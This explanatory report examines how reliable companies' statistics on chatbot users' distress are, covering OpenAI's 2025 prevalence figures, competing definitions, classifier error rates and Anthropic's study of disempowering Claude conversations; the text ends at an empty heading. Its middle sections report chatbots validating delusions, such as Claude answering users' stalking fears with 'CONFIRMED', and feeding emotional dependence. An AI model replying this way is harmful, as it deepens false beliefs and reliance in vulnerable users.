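# How reliable are AI companies' own statistics on user harm and distress

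## The published figures and the terms needed to read them

Some AI companies publish estimates of how many people show signs of a mental health problem in what they write to a chatbot. Each company runs software over its users' private conversations and counts those that match its own definition. Outsiders cannot read the conversations, so they cannot repeat the count. The best-known estimates come from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

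The figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, a blog post of 27 October 2025. Most of the post is about an update to ChatGPT's default model, which the company estimates led to 65 to 80% fewer replies that break its own rules. The post also gives figures for three groups of users.

| What OpenAI counted | Share of users active in a given week | People, at 800 million weekly users | Share of messages |
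|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | about 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | about 1.2 million | 0.05% (broader definition) |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 1.2 million | 0.03% |

OpenAI published only percentages. The head counts come from readers such as Platformer, a technology newsletter, which applied the percentages to the more than 800 million people then using ChatGPT each week and called the results "disturbingly large in absolute terms". OpenAI called the same conversations "extremely rare". The two descriptions are consistent, because 0.07% is about one user in 1,400, or about 560,000 of 800 million.

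Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* describes this as the first disclosure of its kind by an AI firm of such a size. OpenAI published it as legal scrutiny mounted, and had only recently begun counting. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the company's investigators at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. OpenAI's post gives no figure from an earlier period, so it does not show whether distress among users was rising or falling.

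### Reading the table

OpenAI notes that some users show signs of more than one kind of risk, such as self-harm together with emotional reliance, but it does not say how many. Adding the three rows gives 0.37% of users, or nearly 3 million people, but this counts anyone in more than one group repeatedly. If the groups overlapped as much as possible, the total would be just 1.2 million. If the shares are correct, the number of distinct users is between these two figures. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* repeats a figure from the magazine *Wired* of about 2.4 million people possibly expressing suicidal thinking or putting the chatbot ahead of relatives, school or work. That figure is an upper limit because it is the sum of the second and third rows.

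Other retellings mislabeled the figures. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) lists suicidal thoughts among the signs counted in the 0.07% figure, although OpenAI counted those separately. Platformer's summary says that 0.15% of users "express suicidal intent", but OpenAI wrote of *indicators* of *potential* planning or intent. Those two qualifiers matter because a person can show an indicator without having the intent.

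The message shares are smaller than the user shares, as expected, because someone in distress also asks ChatGPT for recipes and help with spreadsheets. If the users in the first row sent as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages carried the signs OpenAI was looking for (0.01 divided by 0.07). The fraction is lower if they wrote much more than average, as a sleepless person in a manic episode well might. This estimate is rough because a share printed as 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, a threefold range.

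OpenAI was fairly open about the uncertainty in its numbers. It said they came from an "initial analysis" and warned that, because these events are so uncommon, small differences in method can change the result substantially. It wrote that the estimates "may change materially" as it refines its *taxonomies* (its written guides to what counts as a case and what a good reply looks like), as its measurement matures and as its users behave differently. Later measurements may not be directly comparable with these, so a future OpenAI figure of, say, 0.10% for suicidal planning would not by itself show that fewer users were suicidal.

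No such figure seems to have followed. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) puts the number of weekly users at more than 900 million but gives no new share of users in distress. If the October shares still held, the three groups would have grown to about 630,000, 1.35 million and 1.35 million, but nothing in the update supports that assumption. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes the high-risk cases as "rare" and "uncommon" without giving a number. It also reports that OpenAI had begun to keep short notes on safety-relevant context from earlier conversations, so that ChatGPT could notice a risk that no single conversation reveals. If the company ever used such notes to measure prevalence, it would find cases it used to miss, and the share could rise even if the users had not changed.

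OpenAI's first report on teenagers, in October 2026, included a different kind of statistic, the time they spend using ChatGPT. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story, gives an average of under 15 minutes a day and says fewer than 2% of teens used the chatbot for over three hours straight. Time spent is a poor substitute for a measure of distress, because a teenager can write a desperate message in a minute.

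### The clinical terms

*Suicidal ideation* means thoughts of ending one's life, from a passive wish to be dead to a plan with intent. Someone who writes "everyone would be better off if I didn't wake up tomorrow" expresses suicidal ideation but not a plan.

Because the term is broad, the two percentages in the table's second row measure different things. OpenAI's user share covers only the severe end, *explicit* indicators of potential *planning or intent*, while its message share covers "explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent". The person who wrote the sentence about not waking up might be counted in the message share but not in the user share. A calculation like the one-in-seven one therefore doesn't work here. Nor is 1.2 million an estimate of everyone who mentions suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in a week. If the detection is otherwise accurate, the number who do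 must be higher, and OpenAI has not said by how much.

*Psychosis* is a loss of contact with reality, which can involve delusions (fixed false beliefs) or hallucinations. In its coverage of OpenAI's figures, the Australian Psychological Society quotes Psychosis Australia, which describes psychosis as "alterations of thinking, beliefs, feelings and emotions, motivation and perception". OpenAI's post includes a sample conversation in which the user believes that aircraft over the house are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones.

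*Mania* is a period of abnormally raised mood and energy, often with grandiose ideas and little sleep. For example, a person with mania might sleep two hours a night for a week and write that they have found the equation that will end all wars.

A clinician who suspects either condition can ask questions, watch the patient and talk to the family. OpenAI had only text, and it reported "possible signs", which are far less than a diagnosis.

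*Emotional reliance* is attachment to a chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. The term covers a man who cancels on his friends every weekend to talk to ChatGPT, but not one who chats with it every evening and still sees his friends as before. OpenAI's taxonomy draws the same line between healthy engagement and concerning use. However, the published statistic is more loosely worded. "Potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment" could describe both men, and OpenAI does not specify in the post how much damage to the rest of a person's life it required before counting them.

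### The statistical terms

*Prevalence* is the share of users, conversations or messages that meet a definition in a stated period. If 3 of 2,000 users meet the definition during one week, weekly prevalence among users is 0.15%. Prevalence depends on the period. The yearly total for suicidal planning could be anywhere from about 1.2 million people, if the same 1.2 million show it every week, to tens of millions, if they are different people each week. OpenAI published nothing that shows where in that range the total lies.

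A *classifier* is a model that labels text as belonging to a category or not. For example, it may have to label the message "I can't do this any more" as written by someone who is suicidal or by someone who is stuck on their homework.

Classifiers make two kinds of mistake, and an invented example helps distinguish how each is measured. Suppose users express suicidal intent in 100 of 100,000 conversations. A classifier flags 80 of those 100 and misses the other 20. It also wrongly flags 200 of the remaining 99,900, including a novelist's draft and a student's essay on *Hamlet*.

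*Sensitivity*, which OpenAI calls *recall*, is the share of true cases that the classifier flags (here 80 of 100, or 80%). *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it does not flag (99,700 of 99,900, or 99.8%). *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are true cases (80 of 280, or 29%).

This classifier is right about nearly every ordinary conversation, yet most of its flags are wrong, because there are so many ordinary conversations that even a small error rate produces more false flags than correct ones. This is the main reason rare events are difficult to count. OpenAI gives a medical example in a footnote. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

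The same footnote describes a trade-off. A classifier set to flag more readily catches more true cases (higher recall) but also wrongly flags more novelists (lower precision), while a stricter one misses more true cases. "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives", OpenAI writes. False alarms raise a prevalence figure, so anyone who just counted flags in the example would report 280 cases where there were 100. Missed cases lower it, and some are bound to occur. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who turn to chatbots in a mental health crisis, points out that expressions of distress can be indirect, metaphorical or deliberately obscured because of stigma.

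A reader would need both the precision and the recall of OpenAI's system to judge which error is larger. The post gives neither, and OpenAI does not say there whether it corrected the percentages for false alarms before publishing them. The remark about tolerating false positives is only weak evidence of an overcount, because it concerns what the system flags, and the published estimates may have gone through further steps.

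### Distress, undesired responses and harm

The percentages in the table bear only on how many users are in distress. Readers may also want to know how often the chatbot replies badly to these users or how many people it harms, but the percentages don't measure either.

*User distress* means signs of a mental health problem in what a user writes, whatever caused it. OpenAI rightly stresses that emotional distress is "universally present in human societies", so any product with enough users will have some who are distressed. This is a good reason not to read 1.2 million as a count of people harmed by ChatGPT, but it isn't evidence that ChatGPT harms no one. The 0.15% includes both a woman who has had suicidal thoughts for years, mentions a plan to ChatGPT and gets a reply that persuades her to ring a crisis line, and a woman whose despair ChatGPT made worse.

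An *undesired response* is a reply by the model that breaks the company's own rules for sensitive conversations. One such rule forbids content that feeds unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI describes a test for this, graded by another language model, in an addendum to GPT-5's system card (the safety document that accompanies a model). A reply that told a lonely user that no friend would ever understand them so well would presumably fail. In its October 2025 post, OpenAI did not disclose how often undesired responses occur in *production traffic*, meaning real users' conversations. It gave relative reductions without a starting rate, and scores on test conversations it chose for their difficulty. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes a set of tests called "Production Benchmarks", which OpenAI built from hard cases, and OpenAI cautions that the error rates do not represent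 average traffic.

*Harm* means that a person ended up worse off partly because of the chatbot. Establishing this requires finding out what happened to the person after the conversation and judging what would have happened without it, and a transcript alone isn't enough for either. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* cites OpenAI's 0.15% alongside the small number of publicly documented cases in which people were harmed, and concludes that overall prevalence and causal mechanisms remain unclear. People can also be harmed without being counted in any of the table's rows, because they never wrote anything that a classifier would recognise.

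OpenAI's wording does not always distinguish a user in danger from a dangerous reply. Its footnote on precision and recall describes detecting "unsafe" conversations, which could mean either.

Emotional reliance is the category where it is hardest to separate users' distress from harm caused by the chatbot. Attachment to ChatGPT, unlike suicidal thoughts or psychosis, can't exist without the chatbot, and a definition that requires damage to relationships or obligations already includes harm. But ChatGPT may not have caused that damage. Some of the 0.15% may have let their friendships lapse because of ChatGPT, while others may have started talking to it because they had no friends left to call. Both groups look the same in a weekly count of messages.

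## What counts as a case of distress

A company has to define distress before it can count distressed users, and that definition probably affects the size of the figure more than any later step. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted mental health conversations twice in the same chat logs, with the same software, and changed only the definition. One count was 23 times as large as the other.

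### One set of conversations, two definitions

McBain and colleagues, who work at RAND (a research institute) and Harvard, started from two figures that seemed to clash. OpenAI had estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Common Sense Media, a group that advises families on technology, had reported that 72% of teenagers had used chatbots as "companions". The researchers suspected that the two organizations had measured different things, and they wanted to know how much the definition alone could change a percentage.

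They took 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat-4.8M, a public collection of chat logs, and had a language model score each one on four scales: topicality (how central mental health is to the conversation), intent (how far the user seeks help or guidance), clinical language (talk of diagnoses and treatments) and affective risk (how severe the distress is). A score of 0 meant absent, 1 limited or peripheral, and 2 central. They then counted under two definitions:

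- **Conservative:** the participant is an identifiable real person who explicitly seeks help for a psychological problem. This gave 1,317 conversations, or 0.21%.
- **Expansive:** the topicality score is at least 1, whoever the conversation is about and whether or not anyone asks for help. This gave 30,394 conversations, or 4.90%.

The message "I've had panic attacks since my divorce, how do I stop them?" meets both definitions, while a request for a short story about a depressed lighthouse keeper meets only the expansive one. A journalist using these results could truthfully report that either one in 470 or one in 20 ChatGPT conversations concerns mental health, depending on the definition.

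Chance explains little of the gap, because the sample is so large that the margin of error on the lower figure is only ±0.01 percentage points. About a third of the conversations the classifier flagged in a validation sample were false alarms, but errors on that scale are too small to explain a 23-fold difference.

People also disagreed about what counts. Two of the researchers applied the finished criteria to 370 of the conversations and gave different answers on 22 of them. Their 94% agreement rate is inflated by the many chats that are plainly about something else, such as code or homework, and are easy to classify. Corrected for chance agreement, their score was 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of their disagreements were presumably over borderline cases, which matter most when what is being counted is rare.

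Neither percentage can be applied to ChatGPT's users in general. As epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026) points out, the collection holds only conversations that users chose to make public, and people may hold back their worst moments when they know that strangers can read them. McBain and colleagues also counted conversations, whereas OpenAI's best-known figures count users. The figure of 23 is not a margin of error for OpenAI's 0.15%. Both definitions ignore the affective-risk score, so neither measures how many people are in crisis. The result is best read as a reason for caution about any percentage that a company publishes without a precise definition.

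McBain and colleagues recommend that future reports separate conversations into three tiers. Crisis or high-risk conversations need reliable detection and a way to escalate them. For clinically framed conversations, such as a question about living with obsessive-compulsive disorder, the concerns are whether the chatbot answers accurately and whether it refers people to care. Broad emotional or interpersonal conversations may call for attention to dependence and to the user's age. OpenAI's figures on suicide, psychosis and mania belong in the crisis tier, and its figure on attachment belongs in the broad one. It gave no figure for the clinical tier in its October 2025 post.

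The tiers would make companies' reports easier to compare, but someone would still have to decide where one tier ends and the next begins. A user who writes "I've stopped taking my lithium and I feel fantastic" could belong in the clinical or the crisis tier. McBain and colleagues do not say how many of their conversations fall into each tier.

Other researchers define cases differently. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), a study of Reddit posts, includes distressing life challenges in its definition of mental health conversations, so a man upset about losing his job would qualify. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) describes a classifier for mental health crises that assigns each conversation exactly one category. It would count a user who is both suicidal and delusional in one category, whereas OpenAI would count the same user in two. The one-label rule therefore produces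 a lower count in each category for the same group of users.

### OpenAI's wording

OpenAI describes its taxonomies in the October 2025 post but does not reproduce them there, so readers have to work from the short phrases attached to each percentage.

The 0.07% covers "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania". This wording requires only weak evidence, but of a severe problem. A frantic message about stolen thoughts qualifies even if its cause is uncertain. It is less clear whether the figure includes a calm user who has believed for years that a radio presenter sends her private messages. OpenAI's taxonomy classes such "isolated delusions" as a less severe signal, but OpenAI does not specify in the post whether they count.

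The group "related to psychosis or mania" excludes panic attacks, eating disorders and depression. OpenAI explains that its work on suicide already dealt with depression in its most acute form. But a person who is too depressed to get out of bed and has no thoughts of suicide appears in none of the three groups. The company's labels can mislead on this point, because in its system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI gives the name "mental health" to a test category that covers only isolated delusions, psychosis and mania. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, complained that the card has "vanishingly little detail" about its tests beyond such category names.

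The 0.15% figure for suicide covers users whose conversations include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It leaves out users who only hint at suicide or express a passive wish to be dead. It also leaves out people who injure themselves without wanting to die, even though the figure appears under the heading "Self harm and suicide".

Read literally, the phrase "have conversations that include" covers a mother who pastes in a note she found in her daughter's room. OpenAI probably meant the user's own intent, since it writes in the same passage about detecting when a user may be having such thoughts, but the wording of the statistic isn't limited to that. Bentley et al. (2026) and Platformer both omit the word "potential" when they cite the figure.

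The figure for attachment is the vaguest. The phrase "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment" implies a normal level, but OpenAI doesn't say whether that is the user's own level a month earlier or the average user's. Its post illustrates emotional reliance with a user who likes talking to AIs "more than real people". The example doesn't show that this person has lost a friend or missed work. The wording also leaves out people who depend on ChatGPT without feeling affection for it, such as a woman who can no longer choose a meal or answer her sister without consulting it.

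### How clinicians define the same conditions

Clinicians grade suicidal thinking by severity. The Research Foundation for Mental Hygiene's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2008) is a patient interview with five levels of ideation: a wish to be dead, active but nonspecific thoughts of suicide, thoughts that include a method, intent to act, and intent with a plan. In research on the scale, people at the two highest levels were more likely to attempt suicide later, which is a good reason to count those people separately.

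OpenAI's user share roughly matches those two levels, and its message share, which includes implicit signs of ideation, could cover all five. But the similarity is only in the wording, and OpenAI's post does not mention the scale. An interviewer asks every patient the same questions, and the screening version covers the past month, whereas OpenAI can count only what users choose to type within a week. Someone who would answer yes to every question in a clinic might not mention suicide to ChatGPT. The full scale also rates suicidal behavior separately from ideation, so it records a recent attempt even if the patient now denies any intent. OpenAI's wording does not mention past attempts.

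The definition of mania includes how long the symptoms last and what effects they have. According to *Mania*, an entry by Lenihan, Ruble and Jamison in a Johns Hopkins guide for clinicians, the raised or irritable mood and extra energy must last at least a week, or any length of time if the patient has to go to hospital. They must be a noticeable change from the person's usual behavior, and they typically cause marked impairment at work or in social life.

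Psychosis is a set of symptoms found in several illnesses, which clinicians tell apart partly by how long they last. Under DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, brief psychotic disorder lasts at least a day but less than a month. A diagnosis of schizophrenia requires signs of illness for at least six months and a decline in work, relationships or self-care. For both diagnoses, the clinician must also rule out drugs and physical illness as the cause.

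One week of text can't settle whether a user counts as a case of distress. Suppose a user sends forty messages between two and five in the morning about his plan to buy an airline. He may be in a manic episode, he may have taken a stimulant, or he may work nights and always write like this. To decide, a clinician would want to know when the behavior began, how it compares with his usual behavior, and, from his wife, whether he has emptied their savings account. The chat log may contain none of this. A count that runs from Monday to Sunday includes only two days of an episode that started on Saturday, and comparing him with his usual self takes months of earlier history.

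OpenAI's 0.07% figure is not comparable with the rates of psychosis or mania that psychiatrists find in surveys. It can include people who would never receive a diagnosis and miss people who are severely ill, such as someone who doesn't use ChatGPT during a manic episode.

### Six hard cases

The table applies the published definitions to six invented conversations. The answers are judgment calls, because neither OpenAI nor McBain and colleagues have published rulings on cases like these.

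| Conversation | Conservative definition | Expansive definition | OpenAI's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novelist asks for a scene in which the heroine decides to end her life | No | Yes | Unclear |
| A parent writes that their son wants to die and has chosen a date | Probably | Yes | Unclear |
| A psychiatry student asks for the signs of mania | No | Yes | No |
| An office worker jokes "I'll kill myself if this meeting runs past five" | No | Perhaps | No, if the joke is recognized |
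| A user writes that God spoke to them in prayer last night | No | Perhaps | Unclear |
| A user writes "Thanks for everything. I've found a home for the cat, so you won't hear from me again" | No | Perhaps | Not in the user share, perhaps in the message share |

Fiction is hard to classify because some people use it to write about themselves. Transluce, an AI research lab, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of AI models for an evaluation published in August 2026. It found that recent models are still willing to help with creative writing even when details suggest the piece may be about the user's own suicide, and called this a gray area. A definition of distress that excludes all fiction will miss some of these users, but counting fiction will also bring in crime writers.

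The parent's conversation concerns a real emergency, but the person in danger is the son. It belongs in a count of suicidal crises involving ChatGPT, but not in a count of suicidal users.

A student who looks up the signs of mania and an office worker who jokes about suicide are easy to classify only if the conversation includes enough context. The student may have noticed the signs in himself, and people who are suicidal also joke about suicide.

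Religious beliefs are harder to classify. Psychiatrists don't normally call a belief delusional if other members of the person's culture share it. To apply that rule to the user who heard God in prayer, a company would have to know what the user's congregation believes, and a chat seldom includes that information. A definition that made no allowance for religion could count large numbers of devout people as psychotic, while one that exempted religious language would miss a man who has not slept for five nights because he believes he is the Messiah. These errors would probably vary in size between countries and faiths, which could also distort comparisons between them.

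The farewell is the most urgent of the six if it means what it seems to mean, but it falls outside both the conservative definition and OpenAI's user share because the writer doesn't ask for help or state a plan. Narrow definitions tend to select for how explicitly people write rather than how much danger they are in, so a company can't assume that a stricter definition leaves it with the most serious cases.

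### Definitions made for another purpose

A company may have good reason to flag conversations that it wouldn't want to count in a statistic on distress. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, runs a suicide and self-harm classifier on conversations at Claude.ai. The classifier is designed to flag fictional scenarios centered on suicide or self-harm as well as potential suicidal ideation. When it flags a conversation, a banner appears with links to helplines and other human support.

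A broad definition makes sense for deciding when to show the banner, because showing it unnecessarily takes a second or two of a novelist's time, while failing to show it may deprive a suicidal person of a chance to get help. But if Anthropic published the share of conversations that trigger the banner, the figure would overstate distress by an unknown amount, because it would count people working on a screenplay along with people in danger.

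A mistaken flag can also do much more harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026) announces, in Japanese, Trusted Contact, an optional feature that can notify a friend or relative if an adult user may have talked about self-harm in a way that raises a serious safety concern. OpenAI uses trained reviewers as well as automated detection. A false alarm could embarrass the user or damage a friendship. A count of these alerts would probably understate distress, since it would cover only users who had named a contact and whose messages caused serious concern. Neither company has presented such flags as an estimate of prevalence, but anyone who later receives figures from these systems would need to know what the definition was meant to do.

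### How 5 to 10% can stand beside 0.15%

Tom Insel, a former head of the US National Institute of Mental Health, said OpenAI engineers told him that about 5 to 10% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users rely on it for mental health support, according to KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist*. That would be 40 to 80 million people, compared with the 1.2 million in OpenAI's suicide figure.

The evidence for the larger number is thin. It comes from a spoken remark, reported second-hand, that doesn't define "rely" or "support" or state a period. OpenAI did not respond to KFF Health News's request for comment. Still, the remark doesn't contradict the 0.15%, because most people who want support are not suicidal. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), which presents a set of test conversations, gives examples of seeking support such as working through everyday stress, navigating a difficult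 relationship and supporting someone else. If both figures are right and everyone in the suicide group also counts as seeking support, then between 1.5% and 3% of those who use ChatGPT for support show explicit suicidal indicators in a given week.

The remark is also compatible with lower figures for conversations. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations, of which 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. Someone who turns to ChatGPT for comfort in one of every twenty conversations is included in a count of users who do so, but only 5% of their conversations are included in a count of such conversations.

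The period a figure covers matters just as much. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* reports a survey in which 19.2% of young people had ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice. About a sixth of those did so at least weekly, or roughly 3% of everyone surveyed. The engineers' figure of 5 to 10% would be unsurprising if it meant people who had ever used ChatGPT for support, but as a weekly figure it would imply much heavier use of the product.

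According to KFF Health News, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has put the number of users who may discuss suicide with the chatbot at no more than 1,500 a week. That is about one eight-hundredth of OpenAI's published estimate of 1.2 million users who show signs of a suicide plan. Different definitions can't explain the gap, because talking about suicide is the broader category and should give the larger number. KFF Health News does not explain how Altman arrived at his figure. OpenAI's published estimate is the better guide because it at least comes from an analysis of conversations.

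## How distress is detected in conversations

Companies with hundreds of millions of users can't have people read every message, so they use software to detect distress. Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot, "I've written the letters and I've picked the night." The company needs a taxonomy that settles whether this counts as a sign of a suicide plan. People use the taxonomy to label example conversations, and engineers use the labels to train a classifier or to test a general-purpose language model instructed to act as one. The software scores the woman's message, and the company sets the minimum score that counts (the *threshold*). The company also chooses which conversations to run the software on, has people check some of the results, and converts the flagged messages into a number of users.

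A mistake at any step can change the published percentage. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ran such a system on conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, and their paper, *Who's in Charge?*, gives the fullest published account of one. The table compares that account with what OpenAI disclosed in its October 2025 post.

| Step | OpenAI | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | Short description | Full text |
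| Labeled examples | Undisclosed | 50 conversations, one labeler |
| Software | Undisclosed | Claude Haiku 4.5 as a filter, then Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Threshold | Undisclosed | "Severe" on a four-level scale |
| Traffic examined | Undisclosed | 1,499,397 conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 |
| Human check of the software | Undisclosed | Agreement on 350 ratings |
| Sensitivity and specificity | Undisclosed | None for the final ratings |
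| Unit of the result | Users and messages | Conversations |

### The gaps in OpenAI's account

OpenAI's process includes a step called "Validate our approach," in which outside experts review its definitions and policies. OpenAI reports no test of how accurately its software applies those definitions. More than 170 clinicians took part in the work, and OpenAI says they wrote ideal replies, analyzed and rated the model's replies, and gave general guidance. Its list of their tasks does not include labeling users' messages as signs of psychosis or suicidal intent.

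Which messages a company examines matters especially when it is counting users. Suppose the woman with the letters sends 200 messages in a week and mentions her plan in only one. If OpenAI ran its software on a random 1% of all messages, it would have a 99% chance of missing her, even though its estimate of the share of *messages* would be right on average. To count users, a company has to examine everything each sampled person wrote that week or correct for what it left out. OpenAI does not specify in the post which it did.

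Sensitivity is the hardest of the missing numbers to measure, because someone has to find the cases that the software overlooked. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking. At that rate, a reviewer would have to read about 200,000 randomly chosen messages to find 100 examples. Nearly all the other messages would come from people who are not suicidal and might object to a stranger reading what they wrote. This may be why OpenAI did not publish a sensitivity figure.

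### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic and two elsewhere, studied how often a conversation with Claude could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. They call this *disempowerment*. They did not set out to count people with mental health problems, but one of their scales measures how vulnerable the user is, which overlaps with distress.

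Haiku, a small and cheap model, first removed plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, leaving 110,233, or about 7% of the total. Opus, a larger model, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three cover the potential for disempowerment. The other four cover circumstances that might make it more likely: vulnerability, attachment to Claude, dependence on Claude, and treating Claude as an authority. To set the boundaries between levels, the team had another Claude model question a researcher about examples until they seemed clear.

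Opus rated users' vulnerability as severe in about 1 in 300 conversations. This rating covers, for example, people in an acute crisis or with imminent safety concerns. Opus rated the potential for *reality distortion* as severe in 0.076% of conversations (about 1 in 1,300), such as those where Claude confirmed a delusional belief. In one group of these conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were stalking them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

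The vulnerability rate describes users, while the reality distortion rate of 1 in 1,300 mostly describes Claude's replies, so it is closer to a rate of undesired responses than to the share of users who are delusional. It would count a user with no delusions if Claude gave them invented facts, but not a delusional user whom Claude gently contradicted.

Both rates also depend heavily on the threshold. Sharma and colleagues report moderate or severe vulnerability in 31,222 conversations, or about 1 in 48. That is roughly six times the rate for severe vulnerability alone.

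#### Clio

The researchers did this without reading the 1.5 million conversations. They used Clio, a tool that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude while protecting their privacy. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Clio has a language model extract the relevant features of each chat and leave out personal details. It then groups similar chats and removes groups below a minimum size, for example 50 chats. Another model grades each group's summary from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy. *Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced the tool, acknowledges that personal details could still get past several stages, or that a summary could expose something sensitive about a whole community. Anthropic regularly audits the safeguards.

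Clio's privacy protections limit what anyone can check. Removing small groups can drop rare patterns from the written descriptions, though it doesn't affect the 1 in 300 figure, because Opus rates the conversations before they are grouped. Sharma and colleagues also noticed during development that the summaries did not always accurately reflect the conversations. Because nobody read the December conversations, nobody could check a sample of those rated severe to see whether Opus was right.

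#### The check against human labels

For the human check, Sharma and colleagues used a different set of conversations, which users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. One person labeled 50 of them, all in English, on the seven scales, producing 350 ratings. The researchers included many that an early version of the software had rated severe, because a random 50 would probably have contained none.

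Opus gave the same rating as the human in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. Coming within one level is a lenient standard. On a four-level scale, a program that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it unless the human chose "severe". It also counts mixing up "moderate" and "severe" as agreement, although the published rates depend on telling them apart. The share of human-labeled severe cases that Opus also called severe would be more useful, but fifty conversations are too few to measure it well. Because only one person labeled the conversations, there is also no way to know how often two people would have agreed.

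The team tested the filter separately on 5,000 rated conversations. Haiku discarded 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale, but a smaller share of the more serious ones. If Haiku also discarded 12% in December and the researchers made no correction, the true number of such conversations would be about 14% higher than their count. The test treated Opus's ratings as correct, so it doesn't measure how many conversations both models missed.

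The descriptions of the groups show some errors. Opus was supposed to find users who submit to Claude's authority, but it also flagged users who made Claude call *them* "Master". One group rated moderately vulnerable consisted of long role-plays about suicidal or abused characters, in which just two users mentioned their own distress or said they were working through trauma. Such cases are false alarms if the aim is to count people in distress. The researchers acknowledge that their method gives a broad picture, not high-precision estimates.

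#### Potential and actualized disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured *potential* because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or what they did next. A user who asks Claude to write a message breaking up with her boyfriend may be letting Claude make a decision she will regret, or she may have decided weeks ago and want help with the wording.

The researchers call disempowerment *actualized* if the user has adopted a false belief, made a judgment against their own values, or acted against them. Opus looked for signs of this, such as a user sending Claude's draft and then writing "it wasn't me". It found actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actualized distortion of actions in 0.018%. The researchers think these are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to the chat to mention it.

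Actualized disempowerment is closer to harm than anything in OpenAI's post, but the evidence for these two percentages is thinner than for the others. The team adjusted Opus's instructions until its answers matched their own on a "handful" of known examples, so the false alarm rate is uncertain. The narrow confidence interval for reality distortion, 0.045% to 0.052%, accounts only for sampling error, and mistakes by Opus could move the figure much further. A transcript also doesn't show whether Claude caused the belief.

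Privacy rules limited the study to single conversations, so Opus could not link separate conversations by the same person. The study could therefore count someone several times if they opened a new chat each night of a crisis, or miss someone who revealed only a little in each chat. Nobody can convert 1 in 300 conversations into a share of users to compare with OpenAI's 0.15%, also because the conversations aren't linked.

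### OpenAI's earlier study with MIT

Before its October 2025 post, OpenAI had published one detailed account of how it detects emotional content, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). This study, conducted with the MIT Media Lab, analyzed over 3 million conversations. In the October post, OpenAI says its taxonomy of emotional reliance builds on earlier work, probably this study.

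The researchers wrote 25 sets of instructions, each telling a language model to check a conversation for one feature. Five broad classifiers checked for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. If one of these found a match, the system applied related narrower classifiers, which checked, for example, whether the user was seeking support or whether ChatGPT had used a pet name like "honey". Skipping the narrower checks elsewhere saved much computation, but it meant they could not catch signs of distress in conversations that the broad classifiers had missed. The study of Claude had the same weakness.

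Phang and colleagues used classifiers to analyze the ChatGPT conversations, and no one read them. They validated each classifier "against a small set of internal conversation examples" and expected some mistakes. They analyzed only English, and their main analysis covered only conversations in a voice mode. In a preliminary run, most of the classifiers flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations. A company's figure for emotional attachment could therefore rise because more people had started talking aloud to the chatbot.

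Unlike OpenAI's later post, the study compared the classifiers' output with users' own reports. Among about 400 survey respondents who wrote mostly in English, those who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. The researchers also ran a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. Participants who described themselves as lonelier at the start showed more emotional cues in their conversations, and the heaviest users triggered the classifiers more often and reported more dependence.

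The classifiers' output thus tracked self-reported well-being, at least across groups, which is good evidence that they were detecting something real. But this doesn't confirm that they flagged the right percentage of conversations, because lonely people would still trigger them more often if they flagged twice as many conversations as they should. The study also didn't test the detection of suicidal planning, psychosis or mania.

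Phang and colleagues found that a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Among the heavy voice-mode users they studied most closely, the majority rarely or never triggered a typical classifier, but a few triggered it in more than half of their conversations. Such users therefore make up a larger share of a random sample of conversations than of a random sample of users.

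### How accurate such detectors are

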